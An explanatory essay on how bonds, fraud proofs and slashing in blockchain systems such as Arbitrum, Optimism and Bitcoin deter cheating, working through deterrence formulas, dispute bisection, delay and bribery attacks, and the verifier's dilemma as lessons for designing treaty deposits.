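# Bonds, fraud proofs and slashing in blockchain systems as templates for treaty deposits

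## How a forfeitable deposit is meant to deter cheating

A forfeitable deposit is money or another asset that a party hands over in advance and loses if someone establishes that it has committed a stated offence. Bail and tenants' deposits work this way. Over the past decade, some blockchain systems have made deposits, often called "bonds", their main safeguard against fraud. Anyone who wants to process other people's transactions must first post money, and a program takes it away on proof of cheating. Treaties mostly lack anything comparable. A government thinking of breaking one can seldom find out in advance what the penalty would be, and has good reason to doubt that anyone would enforce it. A deposit might both set the penalty in advance and provide a way to collect it.

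International courts depend on the loser's willingness to comply. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, members agree to obey the International Court of Justice in cases to which they are parties, and if one side disobeys a judgment, the other may turn to the Security Council. The Council has never used its power to enforce a judgment (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025), and the veto of its five permanent members is a likely reason. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, the paper cited here, still describes compliance with the Court's judgments as strong. But the Court's interim orders in recent cases against Myanmar, Russia and Israel had little effect, and those are the kind of high-stakes disputes where one would want a penalty.

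The Yukos dispute shows how hard it can be to collect money from an unwilling state. Yukos was an oil company that the Russian authorities broke up. Three shareholders that had together owned most of it took Russia to arbitration in The Hague, and in 2014 the arbitrators awarded them $50 billion. Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts until it lost its final appeal in October 2025. By then interest had raised the sum above $65 billion, according to the shareholders' holding company, quoted by the Associated Press in *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia's final appeal in $50B Yukos case* (2025). In March 2026 London's High Court allowed the shareholders to pursue Russian state assets in Britain. They had so far recovered about $1.9 million, largely by selling vodka trademarks, The Moscow Times reported in *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute*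 (2026). That is roughly three cents for every thousand dollars owed. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) called the prospects of full recovery slim because the sum is so large and Russia obstructs attempts to seize its assets abroad.

In the same dispute, however, England's Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million in security for its appeal there, citing a "real risk" that Russia could refuse to pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. The amount is trivial next to the award, but the timing matters because a court has some leverage over a state that wants its appeal heard and much less once that state has lost. A state that wants to join a treaty is in a similar position to one that wants its appeal heard.

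### Escrow, blockchains and smart contracts

Somebody has to hold the asset in the meantime. If the other side holds it, the asset is called a hostage, a term that covers property as well as people. If a third party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions, the arrangement is called an escrow. The third party is usually a bank or a law firm, but between states it could be an international organisation.

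A deposit can also be held on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and update by common rules, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. On some blockchains, of which Ethereum is the best known, people can install smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules. *Financially Backed Covert Security*, by Faust, Hazay and colleagues, describes about the simplest use of one. Several parties who do not trust each other want to carry out a joint computation, and each pays a deposit to a "judge", which can be a smart contract. If all of them behave, the judge returns the deposits. If one party submits valid evidence that another cheated, the judge destroys the cheater's coins. The network charges a fee for every instruction a contract executes, so re-running the whole computation inside the contract would cost far too much.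 Much of the paper is about narrowing the dispute to a single step that is cheap enough to check there.

Slashing works on a blockchain because the evidence of cheating is itself digital. A smart contract cannot observe the outside world, so it has to rely on someone to report what happened there. Programmers call this the oracle problem. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026), a design for penalising false records in supply chains, states that a ledger can guarantee that a party made a claim and cannot later deny it, but not that the claim is true. Treaties are mostly about missiles, emissions, factories and other things that are not on any ledger.

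### The deterrence condition

Let D be the deposit and G the extra amount a party gets by cheating successfully instead of being honest. Let p be the chance that a party loses its deposit if it cheats. For that to happen, someone has to detect the cheating and then prove it to whoever controls the deposit.

How large D must be depends on what happens to the gain after detection. Suppose first that detection cancels it, for instance because the other parties can reverse a fraudulent payment. The cheater then gains G with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so cheating brings in (1 − p)G − pD on average. It does not pay when

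pD ≥ (1 − p)G, which is the same as D ≥ G(1 − p)/p.

Often, though, the cheater keeps the gain. Cochinescu, who derives both versions, gives the example of a counterfeit part that is already inside the machine by the time anyone proves the fraud. Now the cheater has G for certain and risks only the deposit. The average result is G − pD, and cheating does not pay when

pD ≥ G, which is the same as D ≥ G/p.

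Suppose a cheater stands to gain $1 billion and has a one-in-four chance of losing the deposit (p = 0.25). If detection cancels the gain, the deposit has to be at least $3 billion, because at that size a three-in-four chance of gaining $1 billion balances a one-in-four chance of losing the deposit. If the cheater keeps the gain even when detected, the deposit has to be at least $4 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p with the same gain.

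| Detection probability (p) | Minimum deposit if detection cancels the gain | Minimum deposit if the cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $0.11 billion | $1.11 billion |
| 0.50 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.25 | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.10 | $9 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.05 | $19 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.01 | $99 billion | $100 billion |

The two columns always differ by exactly G. Whether the cheater keeps its gain therefore matters a great deal when detection is likely, but hardly at all when detection is rare, because a low p makes the deposit many times the gain in either case. At low p, the required deposit is also very sensitive to small errors in p. If the cheater keeps its gain, a fall in p from 0.25 to 0.24 adds about $170 million to the deposit, while a fall from 0.05 to 0.04 adds $5 billion. Probably no one could estimate the chance of proving a treaty violation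 to within a percentage point.

Cochinescu recommends the kept-gain condition as the cautious design target wherever a cheater who is caught still keeps the gain. That looks like the right default for treaties too, because a state that has carried out a forbidden weapons test still has the data after inspectors find the site.

Cryptographers call a guaranteed minimum probability p of catching a cheater a "deterrence factor". The term comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, whose basic protocol has a deterrence factor of one half.

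### What the simple condition leaves out

In Aumann and Lindell's original model, honest parties can detect cheating but cannot prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) fixed this by giving the honest party a certificate that it can publish to convince outsiders. States probably lack such proof in most cases. An intelligence service may be nearly sure of a violation but unable to show its evidence without exposing a source. The p in the formula is then close to zero, however good the spying.

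An honest party may also lose its deposit by mistake (wrongful forfeiture). If this happens with probability q, the honest party loses qD on average, and the kept-gain condition becomes (p − q)D ≥ G. With p = 0.25 and q = 0.05, the required deposit rises from $4 billion to $5 billion. An honest party then loses an average of $250 million from joining, so a treaty with careless judges needs larger deposits but gives states less reason to post them.

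The condition also assumes that a party makes a single decision and cares only about its average payoff. Repeated play can weaken deterrence when a violation forfeits only part of the deposit, although Cochinescu writes that repeated play and risk aversion only strengthen it. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) examines companies that post deposits and run AI models for customers. Such a company can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Checkers re-run a random sample of its answers, and a company that fails a check loses a fraction of its remaining deposit. Each detection therefore reduces the amount the company still has at risk, while it can keep saving money on every query.

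The same thing would happen to a treaty that took deposits in slices. Say a state can gain $1 billion a year by cheating, p is 0.25, and each proven violation costs half the remaining deposit. A deposit of $8 billion passes the test exactly, because a quarter of $4 billion is $1 billion. After the first forfeiture only $4 billion is left, the expected loss drops to $0.5 billion a year, and cheating pays from then on. If the state weighs each year's money at 95 percent of the year before, the formula of Shang and colleagues puts the starting deposit at $27 billion or more. (The correction can be much smaller. With checks on 1 percent of queries and a loss of a fifth of the deposit each time, they find that it adds only about 4 percent.)

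Taking the whole deposit at once works in their model because a detected cheat is out of business. A state is harder to remove. Once it has forfeited everything, it has nothing further to lose under the deposit scheme, so the treaty would have to require a new deposit or exclude the state from the treaty's benefits.

### How a deposit differs from a fine, a sanction or a reputation

The economic argument for forfeitable deposits is older than blockchains. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government could keep its enforcers from taking bribes. One of their answers was to pay enforcers enough that they would lose by being dismissed, with higher pay where bribes are larger or detection is less likely. Since this is expensive, the government recovers the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee. The fee works as a bond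 that enforcers earn back over an honest career, forfeiting whatever is still outstanding if they are dismissed for corruption. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trading partners, who can support an exchange by giving each other hostages. He distinguished these reciprocal safeguards from threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage.

A fine has the same purpose as a bond but is collected after the offence, so the collector needs either the offender's cooperation or access to some of its assets. The Yukos shareholders have had very little of either in trying to collect from Russia.

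Sanctions, such as trade bans, do not need the target's cooperation, but other governments must agree on them at the time, often accepting some harm to themselves. Nobody can say beforehand how severe they will be. The remedy that Garay and colleagues propose for the World Court has this weakness. They argue that every state, not only the winner of a case, may take countermeasures (acts that would be unlawful if they were not a reply to a breach) against a state that defies a judgment. More states could then punish a breach, but a government planning one still could not calculate the size of the punishment.

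Reputation is harder to dismiss. Aumann and Lindell expected fear of embarrassment to deter cheating in settings including politics and diplomacy. Faust and colleagues added a financial penalty because an exposed cheat on the internet can return under a new name. A state cannot do that, so its reputation probably deters cheating more than an anonymous account's does, and a deposit would add to that deterrent. But again, no one can check whether a reputation is worth more than G.

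With a deposit the parties fix the amount in advance, and the difficult step, getting a state to part with the asset, comes when it joins and still wants something from the others. After that the outcome depends on whoever holds the deposit and whoever judges the breach. Five questions therefore apply to every scheme, whether the depositor is a computer operator or a government:

1. Who holds the asset? A holder that leans towards the depositor may give it back after a breach, and one that leans towards the other side may find a pretext to keep it.
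2. What counts as proof? In Cochinescu's design the program takes a deposit only when the fault follows from one party's own signed records. If two parties contradict each other, it is certain that one of them is wrong but not which, and people have to sort it out.
3. Who checks, and why would they bother? Monitoring costs money, and if only the first to report a fraud earns a reward, Cochinescu expects too few to watch. (Blockchain designers know a sharper form of this problem as the verifier's dilemma.)
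4. Is forfeiture automatic? If somebody has to approve it, there is room for a veto or a bargain, and p falls. If nobody does, the program carries out mistaken forfeitures as readily as deserved ones.
5. How does D compare with G, given a realistic p?

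## Bonds and fraud proofs in the Arbitrum rollup

Arbitrum One is a good first system for those five questions because its developer, Offchain Labs, has published most of the reasoning behind its bonds, with numbers. It is an optimistic rollup, which means that it computes transactions away from the main blockchain, Ethereum, and Ethereum accepts the reported results unless someone disproves them in time. This saves most of Ethereum's fees because a few machines do the computation and Ethereum only records the transactions and the outcome.

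People who want to use a rollup first "bridge" assets to it by locking them in a contract on Ethereum. Later they can withdraw whatever the last accepted result lists as theirs, so a thief who got a false result accepted could empty the contract. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value in Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, the three leading optimistic rollups, at over $30 billion in February 2025. That month Arbitrum began settling disputes over its results with a new procedure called BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay).

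### One reported result, from posting to ruling

About once an hour, somebody posts a new result to Ethereum. Anyone may do this after depositing 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used in October 2024. The same bond covers one result after another, and the owner can withdraw it once Ethereum has confirmed the latest one. The result is a hash, a short digital fingerprint of all balances and programs on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's technical guide *BoLD* explains that the poster must also commit to the whole sequence of intermediate states that led to it.

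A challenge period of 6.4 days then begins. The transactions are public on Ethereum, so anyone can use them to recompute the result. Arbitrum's rules fully determine that result, so every computer that follows them gets the same answer. If nobody objects during the challenge period, the result becomes final and withdrawals based on it go through.

Suppose instead that the result is false and somebody notices. The objector posts a rival result with another 3,600 ETH as a bond, which a group of strangers can pool through a contract. As in the scheme of Faust and colleagues, the two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step that takes little computation to check. They do this by bisection, repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. They start with the blocks (batches of transactions) between the last agreed result and the new one, of which there can be up to 2²⁶ (67 million). Once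 they have found the first block on which they differ, they bisect the computation inside it, first across up to 2¹⁹ "big steps" and then across the up to 2²³ single instructions in one big step. Opening the big-step level requires a further bond of 555 ETH, and opening the last level another 79 ETH.

After at most 68 halvings, the two sides agree on the machine's state before one instruction but disagree on its state afterward. A contract on Ethereum then executes that instruction and accepts only the correct answer. This is a fraud proof, evidence that lets the main blockchain check for itself that a reported result is false.

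Every claim has a timer that runs only while no rival claim stands against it. After the ruling, the liar has no valid move left, so the honest side's timer keeps running until it has accumulated a full challenge period. The contract then confirms the honest result, returns the honest side's bonds, and sends the liar's to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the system. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* gives the maximum duration of a dispute as two challenge periods, two more days in which a committee can intervene, and a little computing time, which comes to about 15 days.

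### Where the halving comes from

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum worked out the method in 2011 for cloud computing. A customer with a weak computer hires several servers to do the same job, trusting that at least one is honest, and acts as referee if their answers differ. In 2017 Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner brought the idea to Ethereum with Truebit, a market for outsourced computation in which a smart contract referees disputes and holds the deposits. Arbitrum's founders published their own version in 2018 and launched it in 2020. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes that version's two-party contest as not much different from the 2011 one. The main additions were an allowance for attackers who temporarily block the other side's messages, and a "chess clock" for each party that runs only while that party has to move.

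Suppose Daria reports the result of a million-step computation in which she falsified step 700,000. Charlie has run the same computation and got a different result. In each round, Daria has to post the machine's state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Charlie compares it with his own record.

| Round | Midpoint Daria posts (step) | Charlie's record at that step | Steps still in dispute |
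|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Same | 125,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Same | 62,500 |
| 5 | 718,750 | Different | 31,250 |

After ten rounds, fewer than a thousand steps remain, and after about 20, only one does, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A billion steps would take only ten more rounds. Daria gains nothing by lying about a midpoint. If she and Charlie agree on the start of a stretch and disagree on its end, her version must contain at least one wrong step in between, and further halving will find it.

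Treaty negotiators could borrow Arbitrum's method of narrowing a dispute. Two governments may well agree on every item in a declaration except the contents of one building. But they lack Arbitrum's last step, a referee that can check the remaining item and always get the right answer for almost no money.

### How Arbitrum sized the bonds

Arbitrum based the size of the posting bond on the cost of delay rather than the amount a thief could steal. A false result that someone challenges will not get through, but it can hold up everyone's withdrawals for another week. In October 2024 the contract on Ethereum held about $3.4 billion. If the owners could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, a week's delay for all of them would have cost about $3.27 million. Arbitrum therefore recommended a bond of more than $3.7 million, and 3,600 ETH was well above that.

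The calculation assumes a run in which everybody wants to leave at once, and the result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Berger and colleagues count about $10 billion as bridged to Arbitrum. A week's interest on that is $9.6 million, slightly more than the bond was worth in October 2024. In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup examines a rival procedure called Dave, which has a suggested bond of 3 ETH and in which one false result can add 1.75 days of delay. That delay would cost Arbitrum users about 200 ETH in a run, about 1.4 ETH at the average rate of withdrawals, and about 24 ETH if the attacker waited for one of the occasional withdrawals of 100,000 ETH. The 3 ETH bond is therefore about twice what is needed at the average rate, but a small fraction of what is needed in the other two cases. Dave's designers object in *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* that bonds set too high shut out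 people who would have checked honestly.

The two smaller bonds guard against an attacker who tries to bankrupt the defenders. By posting many false claims at one level, the attacker can force the honest side to put up equally many bonds at the level below, where the attacker need not post any. The cure is to make each level's bond several times the size of the next. Accordingly 3,600 is about 6.5 times 555, which is about 7 times 79. With the fees for using Ethereum included, and on the assumption that those fees are very high during an attack, Arbitrum arrives at a "resource ratio" of 6.46. Attackers have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders need. (Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives a ratio of 10 and larger challenge bonds, apparently from an earlier proposal.)

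A higher ratio would be safer, but the bonds multiply from level to level. At a ratio of 1,000, a bond of just 1 ETH at the bottom implies 1,000 ETH in the middle and 1 million at the top. Arbitrum's own figure for that ratio is also 1 million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion, which Arbitrum rejects as unreasonable. Honest participants would have to post the same amount, because the contract cannot distinguish them from attackers at the start of a dispute.

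Any treaty deposit has this drawback too, because members who never intend to cheat have to lock up as much as those who do. Arbitrum plans to pay active posters roughly what they would have earned by staking their ETH to help secure Ethereum, 3 to 4 percent a year. On a $9.2 million bond, that would be around $320,000 a year, a modest price for removing an honest depositor's main objection.

Arbitrum takes bonds in ETH rather than in its own token, ARB. If an attacker seemed to have a chance of winning, the price of ARB might fall, which would make further ARB bonds cheaper and the attack easier. A state that posted its treaty deposit in its own currency or government bonds would create a similar problem, because a serious violation could reduce the deposit's value.

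### Why a $9 million bond can protect billions

The posting bond is tiny by the usual deterrence calculation. Suppose the gain G is the $3.4 billion in the contract and the deposit D is $9.2 million. Even under the milder condition, where detection cancels the gain, the bond deters only if p is at least 99.7 percent. If p were 90 percent, the bond would have to be about $378 million.

Arbitrum can hope for a p that high because everything needed to check a result is public, the answer is the same for everyone, and one honest checker with enough money is sufficient. Once that checker has won, Ethereum discards the false result before anyone can withdraw money based on it. This cancellation protects the billions, while the bond mainly charges the attacker for wasting other people's time.

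Most treaty violations cannot be cancelled afterwards, so they fall under the stricter condition, in which the violator keeps the gain. Even with certain detection, a gain of $3.4 billion would then require a deposit of the same size, about 370 times Arbitrum's bond. Rollups are therefore not evidence that a small deposit can secure a large agreement.

A treaty could get closer to Arbitrum's position where the other parties control what a false declaration would earn. If a state is due a payment or a tariff cut for declaring that it has closed a factory, the others can withhold the benefit until the period for objections ends, so that a lie found in time earns nothing. A fairly small deposit, enough to pay for the inspection and the lost time, might then be enough. A small deposit would not work for a secret weapons programme, which is useful to its owner from the start and needs nothing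 from the other parties.

### Delay attacks

Arbitrum's earlier procedure, in use from 2020, set participants against each other one pair at a time and eliminated anyone who lost a contest. Someone could back the true result and then lose on purpose, a weakness that Arbitrum's developers discussed openly.

An attacker with N accounts could exploit this by using one to back a false result and the rest to back the true one. The attacker would have these accomplices fight the false claimant first, each losing as slowly as the clocks allowed, before any honest party got a turn. The false result would eventually be rejected, but Alvarez and colleagues calculate that N bonds could cause a delay of roughly 2N challenge periods. (*Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, an earlier post from Arbitrum's developers, put it at roughly N.) With ten accounts, withdrawals could stop for some 20 weeks. Honest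 parties could not rely on apparent allies, so each had to post its own bond. Cartesi's *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, from the company behind Dave, traces the flaw to the 2011 method: "it doesn't reveal lies, it reveals liars." Because of this attack, Arbitrum allowed only an approved list of somewhat more than ten well-known parties to post and challenge results.

BoLD attaches the bond to the claim instead of the person. Because whoever posts a result has committed in advance to the whole sequence of states, each halving of the dispute has only one correct move, and anyone who knows the true history can make it. An attacker's accomplice can no longer defeat a true claim by pretending to defend it and losing on purpose, because someone else can continue from the last correct move. Disputes also run in parallel instead of one after another. However many bonds attackers forfeit, they can add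 a delay of no more than about one challenge period, so Arbitrum judged it safe to drop the approved list.

### Bribes to keep a challenge out

An attacker who cannot win a dispute might still try to stop the defender's moves from reaching Ethereum. Ethereum adds a new block every 12 seconds, and the block's builder decides what goes in it. Berger and colleagues study an attacker who pays builders to leave out the defender's moves.

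In their basic model the defender has to get N moves into any of T blocks. The builder of each block takes the higher of two offers, the defender's fee or the attacker's bribe. Let A be the attacker's budget and B the defender's. The attacker can force a win exactly when

A ≥ B(T − N + 1)/N.

In the proof, a defender with budget B who must make N moves within T blocks offers B/N for each move. To win, the attacker must keep the defender out of all but N − 1 blocks, which means paying at least B/N in each of the other T − N + 1. One week on Ethereum is about 50,000 blocks, and a dispute under BoLD takes up to about 60 moves, so the attacker needs roughly 832 times the defender's budget. An attacker willing to spend $10 billion, the total amount that could be stolen, loses to a defender with $12 million. About 2 percent of builders use standard software that ignores bribes and sorts transactions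 by fee, so an attacker has to buy nearly all the space in their blocks. Counting these builders lowers the budget the defender needs to $5.6 million.

Rollups originally chose a challenge period of about a week because Ethereum's community thinks it could agree within that time on a software change to defeat an attacker who had captured the chain itself. These results show that the length also makes bribery expensive. With a challenge period of one day, the same formula would require the defender to have about $84 million.

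Three of the four authors work for Offchain Labs, but the mathematics is easy enough to check, and the assumptions matter more. The model assumes that builders care only about the current block, and it leaves out an attacker who opens several disputes at once to force the defender to make more moves. Even so, an attacker on Ethereum has to pay again every 12 seconds, whereas a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can use one vote to keep a complaint from having any effect.

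### Who gets the forfeited money

Giving a cheater's bond to whoever exposes the cheating can weaken the penalty, because cheaters can expose themselves. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) considers someone who posts a false result and secretly controls a challenger. If an honest challenger appears, the cheater uses the controlled account to win the dispute first. When the winner receives a share α of the bond D, the cheater loses only (1 − α)D. With a share of 99 percent, a bond of 3,600 ETH would put just 36 ETH at risk.

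Lee also describes how a cheater can recover the money without an account of their own. The cheater auctions off a guarantee of being the first to win the dispute. Competing bidders push the price up to nearly the full value of the prize, and the cheater collects the winning bid. Honest challengers end up with almost nothing for their work. Lee suggests delaying rewards, or having challengers commit to their challenges in secret before revealing them.

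Arbitrum's remedy is to have winning defenders who put up challenge bonds share only 1 percent of the forfeited money, while the DAO keeps the rest. A cheater who plays both sides would then lose at least 3,564 of the 3,600 ETH. But this rule also makes the reward for catching fraud small, so it is unclear why anyone would check at all, which is the verifier's dilemma again. The program does not pay the 1 percent automatically. The Arbitrum Foundation works out the amounts, and token holders vote on the payment.

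If a treaty gave the forfeited deposit to the accuser, a depositor could use the same trick by having a friendly government accuse it and quietly return the money. The rule would also reward unfounded accusations. Paying the deposit into a common fund largely avoids both problems, provided that the depositor has little influence over the fund.

### People who can overrule the program

Arbitrum's contracts take bonds automatically, but people can still step in. A two-day grace period at the end of a dispute gives the Security Council, an elected committee with emergency powers (unrelated to the United Nations body), time to intervene. The DAO can also change the length of the challenge period and replace the contracts.

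Optimism, another large rollup, shows why designers want such powers. In June 2024 it began letting anyone post and challenge results. Two months later the Optimism Foundation went back to a single trusted poster (The Block, *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits*, 2024). Three outside audits had found serious flaws in the dispute system. One of them, by Code4rena (2024), listed 5 high-severity and 11 medium-severity vulnerabilities.

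According to Mofi's *Upgrade Proposal #10*, the plan by Optimism's developers for repairing the system, nobody had exploited the flaws and users' money was never at risk. However, some of the flaws would have penalized honest participants. One allowed an attacker to defeat a valid result by presenting a computation that ran one block too far. Another could make honest challengers lose their bonds even when the overall dispute was decided correctly. Wrongful forfeiture was therefore possible even in a system where the facts are entirely digital and anyone can read the program that judges disputes.

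The switch back invalidated all pending withdrawals, so someone who had asked for their money six days before the repair would wait 13 days in total. The Foundation can also blacklist a particular dispute, which seizes the attacker's bonds by human decision. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that a system often in this emergency state depends mostly on its committee's honesty, a dependence that fraud proofs were supposed to remove. The repair, due in September 2024, was to reopen the system to everyone. In *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities*, a later notice about further bugs, the developers write that they still assume bugs exist and rely on monitoring, blacklisting and the trusted poster as backup.

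Treaty designers who promise automatic forfeiture should expect to need a similar committee. Parties facing forfeiture would then have reason to lobby its members, whose power to stop a mistaken forfeiture would also let them stop a deserved one.

### No known forfeiture, and the move to proofs

There seems to be no documented case of anyone losing a bond in a real dispute on Arbitrum One. A commenter on Shoup's analysis writes that the bisection game is "really not happening". Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* demonstrates a dispute by replaying one from Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no value.

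This record is consistent with successful deterrence, but also with a lack of serious attempts, and until February 2025 outsiders could not post a false result on Arbitrum at all. It therefore supports only the modest claim that people find the threat of forfeiture credible enough to trust it with billions of dollars. It is weak evidence of how the procedure would hold up against a rich and determined attacker, such as a state.

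Some designers want to check every result instead of waiting for objections. One tool for this is the zero-knowledge proof, a short certificate that lets a contract confirm with little work that a long computation is correct. Shoup estimated in 2025 that proving all of Arbitrum's hourly results could cost up to $14 million a year. Users would then no longer have to wait a week, unless the rollup also had a human committee to guard against faulty proofs, because the committee would need that time to act.

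Shoup's compromise is to produce a proof only when someone objects. The bond then only has to cover the cost of the proof, so it can be about 0.8 ETH instead of 3,600. There is little delay to charge for, because in this design an attacker who cannot also block the defenders' moves adds almost none. The cheaper and more conclusive the check, the smaller the deposit can be. For a treaty, this suggests that spending on better inspections may do more than a larger deposit.

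By late 2026 the shift was only partial. Base, the rollup of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, now requires a bond and a proof with every result. For this routine step, its standard software uses attestations from a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a chip that signs what it has computed, instead of zero-knowledge proofs. Users therefore have to trust the chip, though anyone can challenge a result with a zero-knowledge proof. A security review by Cantina mentions a plan to require two proofs per result. In a public bug hunt in April 2026, stendal (2026) warned that under such a rule a bond could stay locked forever if only one proof arrived, which would again hurt an honest poster.

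Arbitrum still relies on BoLD, and Optimism's manual still describes repeatedly halving a dispute until it concerns a single instruction. Optimism's program for doing this, *op-challenger*, exists because fraud proofs protect withdrawals only if someone notices a false claim and answers it before the deadline.

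## Bitcoin's fork of July 2015 and the verifier's dilemma

Bitcoin had a checking failure in July 2015, although nobody was attacking it. Its ledger grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. Companies and individuals called miners race to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and earns newly created coins. Nobody pays miners to check the previous block, but they should do so before building on it, because the rest of the network will reject an invalid block and every block that follows it.

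### Nine invalid blocks

That summer Bitcoin was moving to a stricter format for digital signatures. Miners put a new version number on their blocks to show that they had upgraded. Once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks carried this number, upgraded miners were to reject any block with the old one.

The count reached 950 early on 4 July. Soon afterwards BTC Nuggets, a small miner that had apparently not upgraded, produced a block with the old number. F2Pool then added four blocks to this branch and AntPool added one, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were not fully checking blocks at the time, although they had signalled that they would enforce the new rule. The five added blocks contained no payments, probably because a miner that has not read the last block cannot tell which payments are already in it.

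The invalid branch lasted an hour and forty minutes, until the miners who checked blocks had built a longer valid one and the others switched to it. A second invalid branch, three blocks long, formed on 5 July. Several large miners together lost more than $50,000 of income. Nobody seems to have used the first fork to spend the same coins twice. On 15 July the standing advice to users of simple wallets was to wait for 30 more blocks than usual, about five hours, before trusting a payment, because many miners were still not checking blocks reliably.

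Miners skipped the checks to save a few seconds to tens of seconds per block, as the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd (2015) explained on the day of the first fork. Ten seconds is nearly 2 percent of the average time between blocks, which matters in a business with thin margins. Todd added that any invalid block would have set off the same chain of events.

These miners faced a penalty. Anyone who extends an invalid block loses the income from the new block, and no court or committee has to approve the loss. The penalty failed to make them check because invalid blocks were so rare. A week later, Nathan Wilcox (2015) illustrated the incentive with a miner called "Charlie the Cheapskate", who skips the checks while everyone else performs them. Charlie saves money at almost no risk, but every other miner can reason the same way.

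### How the dilemma got its name

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma. They wrote about blockchains like Ethereum, where a transaction can include a program that every miner is supposed to run again. A miner who runs it falls behind in the race for the next block, and one who skips it may accept a wrong result. An attacker can exploit this by submitting programs that take a long time to check. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) that Ethereum gave miners no reward for verification. Ethereum relied on mining until 2022.

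One remedy is to pay people who find errors. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) suggests letting Bitcoin miners challenge one another's blocks, with rewards for correct challenges and penalties for false alarms. Forfeited deposits could fund the rewards. But if the deposits deter all cheating, checkers have no errors to find and earn nothing.

### A game between a cheater and a checker

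In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) model the verifier's dilemma as a game between an asserter and a checker. Both authors work for Offchain Labs, Arbitrum's developer. The asserter posts a deposit D and reports a result, which may be false. The checker can check the report at a cost of C. If the checker exposes a false report, the checker receives the asserter's deposit. If a false report is accepted, the asserter gains G and the checker loses L, which could be a deposit the checker has posted. Each cell of the table gives the checker's payoff first.

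| | Asserter cheats | Asserter is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | D − C, −D | −C, 0 |
| Checker does not check | −L, G | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the checker always checks, the asserter stays honest and the checks waste money. If the checker therefore stops, cheating becomes profitable, and then checking is worth its cost again (provided that C is less than D + L). In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other player nothing to gain by switching.

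Let x be the probability of cheating and y the probability of checking. A checker who checks gets xD − C on average, and one who does not gets −xL. These are equal when

x = C/(D + L).

An asserter who cheats gets (1 − y)G − yD on average, and an honest one gets zero. These are equal when

y = G/(D + G).

The second equation is the deterrence condition, holding with equality, for a gain that the cheater loses if detected. A designer therefore cannot treat the detection probability as fixed when setting the deposit D. If the designer raises D, checkers check less until cheating is only just unattractive again.

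The next table shows the effect for a gain of 900. Checking costs 10, and the checker loses 100 if cheating gets through.

| Deposit (D) | Probability of checking | Probability of cheating | Probability that cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 900 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 8,100 | 0.1 | 0.12% | 0.11% |

A larger deposit reduces cheating here, but it also reduces checking, which offsets part of the benefit. The chance that cheating succeeds is the same for a deposit of 900 as for one of 100. It is slightly higher in between, peaking at about 0.6 percent for a deposit of 300 (the square root of G times L).

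This makes Arbitrum's small bond look better. With a $9.2 million bond and $3.4 billion to steal, the equilibrium probability of checking is 99.7 percent. A bond as large as the possible theft would lower it to 50 percent.

Cheating declines in the table only because the checker collects the deposit. Mamageishvili and Felten note that real systems pay out only part of it, but that this does not change the results qualitatively. This holds as long as the reward still grows with the deposit. If a treaty instead pays the whole deposit into a common fund to prevent collusion, the probability of cheating is C/L, or 10 percent in the example, however large the deposit. Raising D from 100 to 8,100 still cuts the checking rate from 0.9 to 0.1, so the chance of successful cheating rises from 1 percent to 9 percent.

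A treaty with a common fund therefore needs another reason for its checkers to work, such as a large L, the loss a checker suffers from missing a violation. A government that would be endangered by a neighbour's secret missiles has a strong motive to look for them, even without a reward. An official at an international agency loses much less from missing them.

### Why more checkers do not help

One honest checker is enough to expose a false result, so the asserter cares only about the chance that at least one checker checks. With n checkers who each check with probability y, that chance is 1 − (1 − y)ⁿ, and the asserter is indifferent when it equals G/(D + G), which does not depend on n. Hiring more checkers therefore makes each one check less often and leaves the chance that at least one does unchanged.

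Mamageishvili and Felten give an example with a theft worth $1 billion, an asserter's deposit of $1 million, checkers' deposits of $100,000 and a cost of $1 per check. A single checker would check 99.9 percent of the time. With twelve checkers, each would check only about 44 percent of the time. In both cases, the chance that nobody checks is about one in a thousand.

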